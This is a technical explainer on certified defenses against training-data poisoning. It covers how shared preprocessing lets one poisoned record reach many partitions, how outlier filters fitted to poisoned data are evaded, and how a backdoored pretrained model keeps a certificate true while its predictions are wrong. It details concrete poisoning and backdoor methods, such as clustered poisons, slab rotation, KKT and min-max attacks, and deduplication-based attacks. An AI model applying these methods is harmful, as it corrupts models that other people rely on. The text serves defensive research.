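Hashing by domain or splitting by month changes the unit a certificate counts, but the proof still requires each unit to affect only one base model. Developers usually clean their data before training, and many cleaning steps use the whole dataset. If a defender runs such a step before the split, one poisoned record can change the training data of many base models, even though the hash function puts that record in a single partition.

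The proof and the way the cleaning steps work imply that shared preprocessing can carry poison between partitions, but searches of arXiv found no published attack that does this to partition aggregation.

Normalizing images with constants from the entire training set is an easy mistake to make. Levine and Feizi started from published training code that did this even when it trained on only a small part of the set. They called it a minor error and recomputed the constants inside each partition. The error is minor for measuring accuracy, but in a voting defense it would have made every base model depend on every training image, so the theorem would not have applied.

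### The correction

Let D be the raw data and π(D) the preprocessed data, which the defender then splits. The theorem still holds for π(D), so the prediction stays the same if at most r partitions of π(D) change, but the attacker changes the raw data D.

Suppose that one insertion or deletion in D alters at most s partitions of π(D). An attacker who makes m changes can make them one at a time, so they alter at most m × s partitions. The prediction is safe if m × s ≤ r, which gives a corrected radius of

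⌊ r / s ⌋.

The limit s must hold for every dataset the attacker could produce along the way, not only for the data that arrived. The table applies the correction to two earlier radii: 9 from the 30–12–8 vote, and the MNIST median of 509 with 3,000 partitions.

| Partitions that one change can alter (s) | Radius of 9 becomes | Radius of 509 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 509 |
| 2 | 4 | 254 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 |
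| 30 | 0 | 16 |
| All of them | 0 | 0 |

If s equals the number of partitions, k, the defense certifies nothing, because a radius can never exceed k/2.

Dividing by s can be too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation avoids this by checking how the affected models voted. It can do this because a fixed hash function determines which models each example reaches. With shared preprocessing, the attacker may be able to choose the partitions, so the defender has to assume the attacker picks the most damaging ones.

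### Deduplication

Web data contains many copies and near-copies, and developers often keep only one from each group. In the vote of 30 for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 8 for "fox", suppose that each of the 30 partitions whose models voted "cat" contains a different clean photo. No two of these photos are similar enough to count as near-duplicates, so the rule keeps them all.

The attacker now inserts one photo that is a near-duplicate of all 30. The rule puts the 31 photos in one cluster and keeps one. If it keeps the inserted photo, and that photo belongs to one of the clean photos' partitions, the insertion changes 30 partitions. It changes 31 if the inserted photo belongs to a different partition, and 29 if the rule keeps a clean photo instead. Only ten votes need to move for "dog" to win, and the corrected radius is ⌊9/30⌋ = 0.

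One photo can count as a duplicate of many photos that are not duplicates of one another. Some deduplication tools describe each image with a list of numbers and treat two images as duplicates if the similarity of their lists is at least 0.9, where 1 means identical. If 30 photos all have a similarity of 0.81 to one another, none is a duplicate of another, but a photo whose list lies in the middle of the group would have a similarity of about 0.904 to each of them and so count as a duplicate of all 30. Product photos taken in the same studio might be this much alike.

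Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, describe the extreme case, in which every record is close to one point absent from the dataset but not to any other record. Adding that point makes deduplication delete the entire original dataset. They consider such datasets pathological and of little practical interest in data analysis, which is reasonable if nobody is deliberately constructing them.

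Text may be easier to attack. Developers commonly search for long passages that appear word for word in more than one document and remove the repeats. An attacker could write one page that quotes a passage from each of 50 websites, for instance the sentences that give the correct dose of a drug. If the developers delete every copy, all 50 sites lose their quoted passages. If they keep one copy of each, the remaining copies may all be on the attacker's page, which is in a single partition.

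Removing exact copies of whole images does not carry poison between partitions if the hash function uses only the pixels. Identical images then go to the same partition, so removing copies changes only that partition.

It isn't clear how often such an attack would change the vote. In the photo example, each of the 30 CIFAR-10 models would lose one image out of about 1,000, and most of them might vote as before. The certificate no longer holds either way, because the proof assumes that any change to a partition can flip its model's vote.

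### The same failure in differential privacy

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this kind of failure for differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect the trained model. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, they attacked a pipeline that deduplicated its data and then trained with DP-SGD, a standard differentially private training method.

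Researchers picked one CIFAR-10 image as the target and made 256 near-duplicates of it, each similar to the target but not to the other near-duplicates. Deduplication removes the whole group if the target is in the data, but keeps all the near-duplicates if it isn't. Two raw datasets that differ only in the target therefore differ in 256 images after deduplication. The researchers gave the near-duplicates a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern to make them easy to memorize, then tested whether the trained model had memorized them.

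They trained 128 models at each privacy setting, with or without the target. They calculated a lower bound on the true ε from how often they could tell the two cases apart.

| ε according to the analysis of DP-SGD | ε of the whole pipeline, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

Apart from a small failure probability, an ε of 1 means that one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 2.7. With an ε of 7.5, the limit is about 1,800. The researchers say the gap arises because the privacy analysis covers the data DP-SGD receives, not the data people contributed.

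The effect was also large without differential privacy. The researchers inserted one mislabeled copy of each target and used a rule that deletes all duplicates. This let them identify 98% of the targets that were in the training data, with a false alarm rate of 0.01%. An earlier attack that inserted one mislabeled copy without deduplication identified 4%.

If preprocessing turns one changed record into s changed records, the privacy guarantee weakens from ε to sε. The earlier formula for certifying a prediction against k contributors becomes k < ln(p/q) / (2sε), so the number of contributors it covers shrinks by a factor of s, as it does with voting.

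However, the privacy attacker inserts the 256 near-duplicates and learns whether one clean image is present. The poisoning attacker inserts one image and needs a suitable group of clean images to be in the dataset already, because any the attacker added would count against the budget. Debenedetti and colleagues also measured a leak that an attacker could use, whereas changing 30 partitions only removes a guarantee. Their results show that deduplication can amplify one record's influence in a real pipeline, but not that an attacker can change the outcome of a vote this way.

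### Learned quality filters

What one poison can change depends on how the filter decides which pages to keep. The simplest filters use a fixed scoring rule and a fixed cutoff, as in the pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested. It applies preset limits on things like document length and repetition, an English detector with a cutoff of 0.65, and a quality classifier with a preset cutoff for each topic. If the attacker had no influence on the classifier or the cutoffs, a poison can affect only whether it is kept itself, and s is 1. Graf and colleagues did not test whether a poison can change which clean pages are kept.

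If the defender instead keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring records, an inserted record with a high score pushes out one clean record, which may be in another partition. One insertion can then change two partitions, so s is 2 and a radius of 9 becomes 4.

The worst case is a filter that the defender trains on the pooled data. One poison can change the filter's parameters, and every record near the cutoff may then switch between kept and discarded. Unless the defender can bound this effect, s must equal k. Outlier filters that learn what is normal from the same data have this problem too, and it also affects their error bounds.

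An experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues shows that an attacker can make a filter suppress an honest contributor. In federated learning, a defense called FoolsGold reduces the influence of participants whose updates look alike, because one person may control them. The researchers trained a face classifier with five participants, then added a malicious one whose 50 photos all showed the person who appeared most often in the data of the participant it was targeting. FoolsGold left both the malicious participant and its target with almost no influence. The researchers used this to detect whether the target was taking part, but a poisoning attacker could use it to remove someone's contribution.

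Filtering may not make up for a lost certificate, either. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) tested several quality-based selection methods on poisoned fine-tuning data for language models. The methods reliably removed only openly harmful examples, often missed harmful examples that looked benign, and sometimes discarded useful data.

### Normalization statistics

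Standard scaling subtracts the dataset's average from each feature and divides by its standard deviation. One inserted record changes both numbers, and therefore every processed record in every partition, so s equals k. Hu and colleagues get the same result for min-max scaling, which stretches each feature to the range from 0 to 1, and for principal component analysis, which compresses the features into the few combinations that vary most. If preprocessing instead fills in missing values with the average, an inserted record changes only the records that had gaps.

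Adding one all-white image to 50,000 others moves the average by at most 0.002% of the pixel range. The noise in differential privacy can often hide such small shifts, and Hu and colleagues show that scaling usually adds only a modest privacy loss. Partition aggregation has no noise, so its proof treats even the smallest change to a partition as a complete replacement.

Features without a natural limit are more dangerous. Suppose a malware detector uses file size, the largest real file is 100 megabytes, and the defender applies min-max scaling to the pooled data. One inserted record with a claimed size of a million megabytes squeezes all the real sizes into the range from 0 to 0.0001, which makes the feature nearly useless to all 50 base models.

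Research on other types of certificate uses similar steps. For its image experiments, *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* extracted features with a pretrained network, selected the 30 directions with the most variation, and centered and rescaled the data. A certificate computed after such steps covers an attacker who alters the processed features. To cover an attacker who alters the raw images, the defender would also have to show that the attacker cannot influence the choice of directions or the scaling.

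### Vocabularies and tokenizers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) explains, byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary, starts with single bytes. It then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in the whole text into a new token, updating the counts after each merge, until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

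One document that repeats an invented word thousands of times can put that word, and the pieces it is built from, into the vocabulary. These new entries displace others, and every document containing a displaced string is split differently. If the software numbers tokens in the order of the merges, an early insertion also shifts the number of every later token. All the base models receive different input, so s equals k.

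Small parts of a dataset do affect the vocabularies of real tokenizers. Debenedetti and colleagues recovered GPT-2's vocabulary by querying the model and found Reddit usernames in it, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) uses rare vocabulary entries to infer which datasets a tokenizer's developer used. Deleting rare tokens weakened that signal but did not remove it.

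Shared preprocessing matters when base models vote on generated text, as in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. Sharing a tokenizer is the easiest way to make the models' tokens comparable, but the guarantee then depends on the attacker being unable to influence that tokenizer.

### Class balancing and hyperparameters

The arXiv pages found in the searches do not cover poisoning through class balancing or hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses before training), so the results for both are derived from the proof alone.

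Developers often balance a dataset by cutting every class to the size of the smallest. If an attacker inserts one example into the smallest class, the rule also keeps one more example of every other class. With ten classes, one insertion can alter ten partitions, so a certified radius of 9 becomes 0. The limit of ten assumes a stable selection rule, such as keeping the examples with the lowest hash values. If the defender draws the examples at random, a change in the class size may alter the entire selection. Giving rare classes more weight has the same problem as normalization, because one insertion changes the weights that every base model uses.

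Hyperparameters include the learning rate and the number of partitions. Suppose a defender tries two learning rates on 10,000 held-out examples from the pooled data. The first gets 7,016 right and the second gets 7,015. An attacker takes one example that only the first got right and changes its label to the one the second predicted. The scores become 7,015 and 7,016, so the defender trains all the base models with the second rate.

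The theorem holds for a fixed learning algorithm, hash function and number of partitions. Wang and Feizi's rule of thumb sets the number of partitions by training one model on a small share of the data, so the theorem doesn't cover it if the attacker may have poisoned that share.

If the first rate led by 40 correct answers, nine insertions or deletions among the held-out examples could not change the choice, and the radius of 9 would still hold. This works only if the attacker cannot influence the trial models, for instance because the defender trains them on trusted data.

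### Repairs and their costs

Preprocessing each record separately with a fixed rule keeps s at 1. Levine and Feizi resized every traffic sign image to 48 by 48 pixels, but they hashed the original images so that the certificate applied to the data before resizing. They also tried adjusting the contrast of each image separately. With 50 partitions, this raised the accuracy of the vote from 89.20% to 91.84% and the median radius from 20 to 23. However, such rules cannot find duplicates or otherwise compare a record with the rest of the data.

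**Processing inside each partition** means splitting the raw data first, then deduplicating, scaling and balancing each part separately. This also keeps s at 1 and needs no trusted data, but small partitions give poor statistics. MNIST split into 3,000 partitions leaves 20 images in each, so the estimated average of a pixel is typically off by about a fifth of its standard deviation. Deduplication also misses near-copies in different partitions, so a widely copied text can reach many base models and make their mistakes more alike. Assigning records to partitions by hashing a fingerprint of their content reduces this problem.

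A defender can use **fixed constants**, setting the averages, tokenizer, quality classifier and hyperparameters from data that the attacker could not have touched. This keeps all the base models consistent and takes little computation. But it requires trusted data that resembles the training data, and Hu and colleagues note that methods of this kind depend on having high-quality public data. Constants also go out of date. An old tokenizer, for example, splits new names into many pieces. A pretrained model that supplies features to every base model is a much larger constant, with the same requirement for trusted data.

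Deduplication is the hardest step to give up. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that developers keep using it despite their attack, because models memorize repeated data much more readily. A defender with trusted dates could process records from oldest to newest and discard only near-duplicates of records already kept. If an attacker inserted a photo after the 30 clean ones, only that photo would be discarded. The rule wouldn't help if the attacker inserted the photo first, which could still block all 30.

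Hu and colleagues propose refusing to train on datasets that are too fragile, provided that the decision to refuse also protects privacy. In a poisoning defense, this rule would let an attacker stop the training by making the data look fragile.

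## Why do error bounds for outlier filters fail when the filter learns from poisoned data?

Steinhardt and colleagues derived a bound on average error for defenders who filter outliers from the data and then train a single model. Learning the filter from pooled data undermines this bound, just as it can cancel a voting defense's guarantee. Their strongest results are for a filter that the attacker cannot influence, and they found that a filter fitted to the poisoned data can be far weaker.

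### The defender and the filter

The attacker adds εn poisoned examples to a clean training set of n examples, where ε is a fraction such as 0.03. Percentages of poison in this section are relative to the clean data, so "30% poison" means 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

The defender chooses a feasible set F, which contains every example the filter would accept, and trains only on examples in F. Steinhardt and colleagues study two filters for two-class tasks. Both use the center of each class, which is the average of the examples with that label.

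- The sphere filter discards an example whose distance from the center of its own class exceeds a set radius.
- The slab filter draws a line through the two centers and measures distance only along that line. It discards an example that lies too far from the center of its class.

Write μ_y for the center of the class that the example's label names, and μ_−y for the center of the other class. The filters keep an example (x, y) if

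sphere: ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

slab: |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y

where r_y and s_y are thresholds. The slab filter ignores any difference that does not help to separate the classes, and the sphere filter limits how far an example can stray in other directions. The researchers use both at once.

A fixed filter has a feasible set that the poisons cannot change. One example is a text filter that accepts only documents made up of words from an approved list. Another is an oracle, a filter that uses the true centers. No real defender has an oracle, but it is a useful test, because a dataset that an attacker can ruin despite an oracle is probably also vulnerable with any realistic filter of the same type.

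A data-dependent filter estimates the centers from the data that arrived, including the poisons. A defender can actually build this one.

### Deriving the bound

The model is a support vector machine, a linear classifier that learns by minimizing the hinge loss. With labels y of +1 or −1 and model weights θ, the loss on one example is

ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩).

The loss is 0 when the model is right by a large enough margin, and it grows without limit as the model becomes more confidently wrong. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss is never lower than the error rate. If the average loss is 0.07, the model misclassifies at most 7% of examples.

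Let C be the clean data, P the poisons and L(θ; S) the total loss of model θ over a set S. The defender ends up with the model θ̂. The derivation has five steps:

1. Replace the loss on new data with the average loss on the clean training data, L(θ̂; C)/n. This is an approximation.
2. Add the loss on the poisons that pass the filter. Losses are never negative, so the total can only rise, and this step is always valid.
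3. Pretend that the filter discards no clean examples, so that the defender trains on all of C and on the poisons inside F. This is the other approximation.
4. The model from step 3 has the lowest possible loss on its own training data. The worst case over all attacks is therefore M = max over P inside F of [min over θ of L(θ; C ∪ P)/n].
5. Reverse the order of the maximum and the minimum, which can only raise the value, because the attacker now picks the poisons after seeing the model. Against a fixed model, the best attack uses copies of the one example in F with the highest loss.

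The result is a bound that holds for any choice of θ:

M ≤ U(θ) = L(θ; C)/n + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y).

The approximation in step 1 could fail if the model overfits, meaning that it does well on its training data and badly on new data. Steinhardt and colleagues show that if the defender limits the size of the weights, the gap between training and test error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The approximation is safer on a dataset with many examples and few features than on one with about as many features as examples.

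Step 3 is reasonable if the filter discards few clean examples that matter. The researchers' example thresholds remove 30% of the data, which is a lot, so a developer should check how much the filter reduces accuracy on clean data. This check is straightforward with a fixed filter because the attacker cannot influence which clean examples it discards. With a data-dependent filter, an attacker could try to get especially useful clean examples discarded. In a later paper, the same three researchers (Koh and colleagues) mention this kind of attack but do not try it.

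### One algorithm for the bound and the attack

Since U(θ) is a valid bound for every θ, the developer looks for the θ that makes it smallest. The algorithm starts with a model whose weights are all zero and repeats these steps εn times:

1. Find the example in F on which the current model has the highest loss.
2. Compute U for the current model and remember the lowest value so far.
3. Add the example from step 1 to a list of poisons.
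4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the clean data and on that example.

At the end, the lowest U is an upper bound on M. The list of poisons is an attack that the developer can run, and the training loss it causes is a lower bound on M. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that for a convex loss such as the hinge loss, the gap between the bounds shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows. A small gap means that no attack within the framework could do much more damage than the one already found.

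The certificate has a narrower use than the radius of a voting defense, because computing U requires the clean data, which a defender who has received poisoned data doesn't have. It is meant for the design stage, when a developer can test a defense on known datasets. It is also limited to convex losses. A neural network's loss is not convex, so an attacker might steer training toward a bad solution that the bound does not account for.

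### Results with the true centers

The researchers tested the oracle on two image tasks. In MNIST-1-7, the model distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, with 13,007 training images of 784 pixels each. In Dogfish, it distinguishes dogs from fish, with 1,800 training images, each described by 2,048 features from a pretrained network.

With 30% poison, the certified error was at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. No attack the researchers tried pushed the error above 4% on either dataset. Their own attack did more damage than two simpler ones, one that flipped labels and one that moved the poisoned points step by step to raise the test loss. It placed most of the poisoned points almost on top of each other, at the edge of the feasible set.

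Text was much easier to attack than images. The IMDB dataset has 25,000 film reviews, and the model's input is which of 89,527 words each review contains. With 3% poison, the error rose from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true class centers. The researchers attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which let the attacker change a review in many ways without moving it far along the line between the centers. The classes are also closer together than in the image tasks.

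The certificate held on IMDB, where its upper bound was well above the damage from the attack. The bound was high enough that a developer who computed it would have known not to rely on the filter.

### Results with estimated centers

The researchers then let the filter estimate the centers from the poisoned data. The table compares the two versions with 30% poison.

| Dataset | Error without poison | Highest error found, true centers | Certified error, true centers | Error under attack, estimated centers |
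|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 4% | 10% | 22% |

**The proof of the 7% bound assumes a fixed filter, so a 40% error with estimated centers does not contradict it.** The derivation uses this assumption in step 5, where the attacker simply picks the worst example that F accepts. If the filter learns from the data, each poisoned example can change which others the filter accepts, and the worst attack may need to combine several kinds of poison. Someone who deployed the filter with estimated centers because of the 7% bound would be relying on a certificate for a different defense.

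The framework can still give a bound when the filter learns from poisoned data, but a weaker one. Steinhardt and colleagues show that for this model and these filters, the worst attack on a given model needs at most four distinct points, two in each class. For a given split of the poison among the four, a standard optimization method finds the best positions for the attacker. With 5% poison or less, they could still certify both image datasets, and the worst training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12.

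The certificate for a filter that learns from poisoned data is less reliable than the one for the oracle filter. The algorithm samples splits at random and keeps the most damaging one it finds. If it misses the worst split, the reported bound is too low. The proof that the attack and the bound converge also no longer applies, because a mixture of two attacks that pass the filter may not pass it.

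### How far can the attacker move the filter?

The simplest case has one class and one dimension. Put the true center at 0, and let the filter keep everything within a distance r of the estimated center. The attacker adds e poisons for every clean example and puts them all at position x. The estimated center is then

ex / (1 + e),

and the distance from this center to the poisons is x / (1 + e). The filter keeps them if this is at most r, so the attacker can place them as far out as

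x = r(1 + e).

If the filter knew the true center, the limit would be r. Because it learns the center from poisoned data, the limit rises to 1.03r with 3% poison and 1.3r with 30%. If all the poison goes into one of two equal-sized classes, the poison fraction e doubles for that class, and the limits become 1.06r and 1.6r.

That modest gain does not explain how the error on MNIST-1-7 could rise from 4% to 40%. The rest of the increase comes from having two classes and more than one dimension.

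#### Rotating the slab

The slab filter measures distance along the line between the two estimated centers. In two or more dimensions, the attacker can turn this line by moving one of the centers sideways, which is impossible in one dimension.

Suppose that classes A and B are the same size and have true centers at (0, 0) and (2, 0). The attacker uses 30% poison, labels it all as A, and puts it at (3, 2.65). The poison is 4 units from the true center of A and, measured along the line through the two centers, 1 unit beyond the center of B.

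There are now 60 poisons for every 100 clean examples of A, which moves the estimated center of A to about (1.13, 0.99). The new line between the centers runs diagonally down to (2, 0), at a right angle to the line from A's new center to the poisons. The slab filter therefore measures a distance of 0 for the poisons and treats them as perfectly typical members of A. They are only 2.5 from the estimated center, so a sphere with a radius of 2.5 accepts them too.

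The attack on MNIST-1-7 worked similarly. It placed almost all of the poison at one point, which turned the slab far enough that this point could lie well beyond the center of the other class.

#### Room in many dimensions

The sphere filter gets weaker as the number of features grows, even if it is centered correctly. Suppose each of d features varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean example is then about √d from the center, because many small deviations add up. The filter needs a radius of about √d to avoid discarding most of the clean data. This radius is 28 for 784 features and about 299 for 89,527.

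With 784 independent features of equal variance, clean examples typically lie about 28 standard deviations from their center, so a distance filter has to allow about that much. A poisoned example can use the full 28 in a single direction, where clean examples rarely stray by more than 3. If the filter estimates the center by averaging the poisoned data, 3% poison placed together at this limit also shifts the center by 0.03 × 28 = 0.84 standard deviations. Real features are not independent and vary unequally, but the example shows why an ordinary distance limit becomes loose in high dimensions.

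#### Discarding a fixed share

Some filters discard a fixed share of each class, such as the farthest 5%, instead of using a fixed radius. If a class has 100 clean examples and 6 poisons, the filter discards 5 of the 106, so at least one poison survives no matter how far away the poisons are. To choose the right share, the defender would need to know roughly how much poison to expect in each class, but the attacker can concentrate it in the smaller one.

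### Attacks with only 3% poison

An attack that needs 30% poison is not very realistic for most systems, so Koh and colleagues limited the attacker to 3%. They tested five filters one at a time. Each filter learned from the poisoned data and discarded 5% of each class.

| Filter | What it discards | How the attacker gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Examples far from the center of their class | Searches only among points inside the sphere |
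| Slab | Examples far from the center along the line between the classes | Searches only among points inside the slab |
| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Clusters the poisons, so that the model has a strong incentive to fit them |
| Singular value decomposition | Examples that do not fit a compressed description of the data | Clusters the poisons, so that the description is likely to include them |
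| Nearest neighbors | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbor | Clusters the poisons, so that they are each other's neighbors |

The last three filters are sensitive to small groups of examples, so a few poisons can make each other look normal. Centers are averages over a whole class, so 3% poison barely moves them. In one test, the attacker computed the filter from the clean data alone and ignored any effect of the poisons on the centers. This attack was only a few percentage points less damaging on spam than one that kept updating its estimate of the filter.

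Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker can replace any set of poisons with copies of just two points, one per class, without weakening the attack or needing more poisons. The result holds for two common linear classifiers, the support vector machine and logistic regression, when the feasible set is fixed and convex, meaning that any point between two accepted points is also accepted.

In a support vector machine, the pull of one class's poisons on the model depends only on their sum, as long as each has a positive loss. The attacker can therefore replace them with the same number of copies of their average and get the same effect. The filter accepts the average because the set of points it accepts is convex. Deleting exact copies helps little, because the attacker can add a small amount of random noise to each one.

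### Three ways to find the poisons

The best poisons are hard to find because the attacker has to predict which model the defender will train on them, so the researchers developed three approximations.

The influence attack starts with two points and moves them in steps. At each step, it estimates how a small change in each point would affect the trained model, moves both points in the direction that raises the test loss most, and moves them back into the feasible set if they have left it.

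In the KKT attack, the attacker first picks a decoy, a model that makes many mistakes on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. One way to get a decoy is to train on the clean data plus some test examples with the wrong labels. The attacker then looks for poisons whose pull on the decoy cancels out the pull of the clean data, so that the defender's training settles at or near the decoy. The attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe this balance mathematically.

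The min-max attack adds one constraint to the 2017 algorithm, requiring every poisoned point to have a low loss under a decoy model. This constraint gets the attack past the loss filter. Without the constraint, the filter held the error on the spam task to 10.0%.

The table gives the error on two text datasets at 3% poison, with the filter that worked best for the defender. Enron is a set of 4,137 emails for training a spam filter. The times are how long each attack took to reach 17% error on Enron.

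| Attack | Enron error (3% without poison) | Time | IMDB error (12% without poison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

The attacks did less damage on the image tasks, as the 2017 bounds had suggested. With 3% poison, the influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and had almost no effect on MNIST-1-7. Koh and colleagues suspect that text is more vulnerable because it has more features and less clearly separated classes, but they leave the question open.

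The two papers expose different weaknesses. With 30% poison on MNIST-1-7, the attack succeeds by moving the filter. The influence attack raised the error by only 1.1 percentage points when it treated the filter as fixed, but by 7.5 when it did not. With 3% poison on text, the attacker mostly exploits the space that the sphere and slab allow, which would exist even if their centers were exactly right.

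#### What the attacker has to know

When the defender used a different loss function or a faster, less exact training method than the attacker expected, the loss filter stopped much of the damage from the attacks. The attacks stayed effective against the other four filters.

Stronger regularization generally made poisoning more damaging to models defended by the sphere filter, even though it limits the influence of any one example. A more strongly regularized model has more trouble fitting the poisons and the clean data together, so it makes more mistakes on the clean data.

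### Can a better filter restore the bound?

#### Trusted data

A defender could estimate the centers from a small set of hand-checked examples. The filter would then stay fixed regardless of the poison, as the derivation requires, and one poisoned example could no longer help another pass the nearest-neighbor filter. Estimates from so few examples would still differ from the true centers, and the filter may discard clean examples that don't resemble the trusted ones.

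Some defenses compare the training data with a set of verified examples, and that set also has to be clean. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five such defenses, all of which failed when less than 1% of the verified set was poisoned. One of them looks for unusual frequency patterns in images, and a single poisoned image among 100 made it perform worse than the random baseline. *SAGE* itself uses a small set of examples that people have marked as clean or poisoned, so it depends on those judgments being right.

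Many defenders have no set of data they know to be clean. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes a way to remove outliers without one, on the grounds that poisons lie much farther out than clean examples of the same class. That is true of many known attacks, but an attacker who knows the rule can choose poisons that lie closer in.

#### Looking for isolated gradients

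Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, agree that clustered poisons easily break filters based on distance. They look instead at gradients, which describe how each example would change the model during training. Their attacker makes small changes to existing images so that the model misclassifies one chosen target. When the model trained from scratch, only 8% of 500 such poisons were responsible for the attack's success, and the gradients of that 8% became isolated early in training. Dropping examples with isolated gradients made several strong attacks ineffective.

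Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee that training on the remaining examples proceeds much as it would on all of them, but this does not bound what an attacker could do. The clustered poisons of Koh and colleagues would probably not look isolated, because copies of a single poison have identical gradients. However, those poisons are outside the threat model of Yang and colleagues because they are new examples, not small changes to existing ones.

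#### Robust statistics

Robust statistics, the study of how to estimate quantities from partly corrupted data, addresses the problem of estimated centers more directly. Koh and colleagues explain that many traditional robust estimators have an error that grows with √d, the same factor as in the sphere example. Newer methods avoid this growth by making assumptions about the shape of the clean data.

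In the sphere example, with 784 features and 3% poison at the edge of the sphere, the center shifts by 0.84 standard deviations. To cause this shift, the poisons must all lie far out in the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 24. A defender who knows that the clean data has a variance of at most 1 in every direction can therefore find the direction with the highest variance, discard the most extreme examples along it, and repeat until no direction has unusually high variance.

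If a fraction e of the data is poison, all at one point, and it shifts the center by a distance t, it adds t²/e to the variance. A defender who accepts at most 1 unit of extra variance therefore limits the shift to √e. With 3% poison, this is 0.17 standard deviations, whether the data has 784 features or 89,527.

The filter still learns from poisoned data, but the proof now accounts for that. The proof requires the defender to know something about the clean data, such as a limit on its variance, and the guarantee fails if that limit is wrong. Text and images may contain small, legitimate groups of examples that look extreme in some direction, and the filter might discard them.

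A good estimate of the center also doesn't bound the classifier's error. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that the theory mostly describes how errors scale as datasets grow and gives few usable numbers for a particular dataset. By 2018, Diakonikolas and others had adapted the approach to classification and regression. Koh and colleagues found the first results promising and suggested designing attacks against it.

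Better outlier detectors, such as generative models, may not solve this problem. Even a perfect model of the clean data cannot always stop an attacker from shifting the data's averages, because the attacker can choose poisoned points that each look plausible but all pull the averages in the same direction.

#### Changing the loss

Part of the attacker's power comes from the hinge loss, which has no upper limit, so a few poisons with very large losses can outweigh many clean examples. If the defender could instead find the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training data, 3 poisons for every 100 clean examples would raise the error on the clean training data by at most 3 percentage points. The original classifier makes at most 3 extra mistakes on the poisons, so a classifier with no more mistakes overall can make at most 3 more on the clean examples than the original did. By comparison,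 test error on Enron rose by about 21 points.

Finding that classifier is computationally hard in general. As a compromise, Koh and colleagues suggest a loss that has an upper limit but is easier to minimize. Such a loss is not convex, so the attacker could try to push training toward a bad solution instead.

#### Newer certificates

*Abstract Gradient Training* and *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, both from 2025, give certificates for the training process. Extending bounds like these to a learned filter would also require tracking how poison could change which examples the filter keeps. One arXiv search for bounds published since 2025 found none for such filters, but it could easily have missed some.

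## What if the pretrained model is already poisoned?

Developers can adapt a pretrained model, a network already trained on a large general dataset, to their own tasks with much less data. In a voting defense, this model is the largest piece of shared preprocessing. If all 50 base models start from the same pretrained network, a backdoor in that network can reach all 50 votes, even if the attacker never touches the dataset the certificate covers.

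### Why the proof stays true

Let g be the pretrained model, D the defender's dataset and f(D, g, x) the prediction for input x. Partition aggregation proves the following:

if the symmetric difference between D and D′ is at most r, then f(D′, g, x) = f(D, g, x).

The theorem compares two classifiers that use the same pretrained model g. If an attacker has replaced g with a backdoored version g*, the theorem also holds for g*, because no step of the proof depends on what the pretrained model has learned. Both of the classifiers being compared then contain the backdoor.

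Suppose the clean pretrained model gives the earlier vote of 30 for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 8 for "fox", with a radius of 9. The attacker's version makes any photo with a certain sticker look like a dog. For a cat photo with the sticker, 48 base models vote for "dog" and 2 for "cat", which gives a radius of 22 with "cat" still winning ties. The certificate is correct, since no attacker can alter this prediction with 22 changes to D. But the prediction is wrong, and its radius is more than twice that of the right answer. The radius depends only on the vote counts, so it is just as large when the models agree because of a shared flaw as when each has learned what a cat looks like.

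The defender would want to know whether f(D, g*, x) equals f(D, g, x), and no limit on changes to D can answer that.

### Label-flip certificates trust the images

Some certified defenses already depend on shared features. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, use a fixed feature extractor to turn each example into a list of numbers, then train a linear classifier on those numbers and the labels. With two classes, labeled 0 and 1, the classifier predicts 1 if Σ αᵢyᵢ is at least 1/2. Here yᵢ is the label of training example i, and the weights are

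α = X (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ h(x)ᵀ,

where X contains the features of the training examples, h(x) the features of the input, and λ sets the strength of regularization. The weights depend only on the features.

To get a certificate, the defender considers what would happen if each training label flipped at random with probability q. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that the classifier would still make the same prediction. The prediction is then safe against r label flips if

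r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

With q = 0.4 and p = 0.99, this covers 19 flips. A sharper version of the bound covers about twice as many.

The researchers stress that their certificates remain valid for arbitrary features. A defender can therefore use any feature extractor, but the certificate also remains valid if the extractor is poisoned. If a poisoned extractor gives a cat photo features like those of the dogs in the training set, the "dog" labels get most of the weight, p is close to 1 for the wrong answer, and the certificate guarantees that wrong answer against many label flips.

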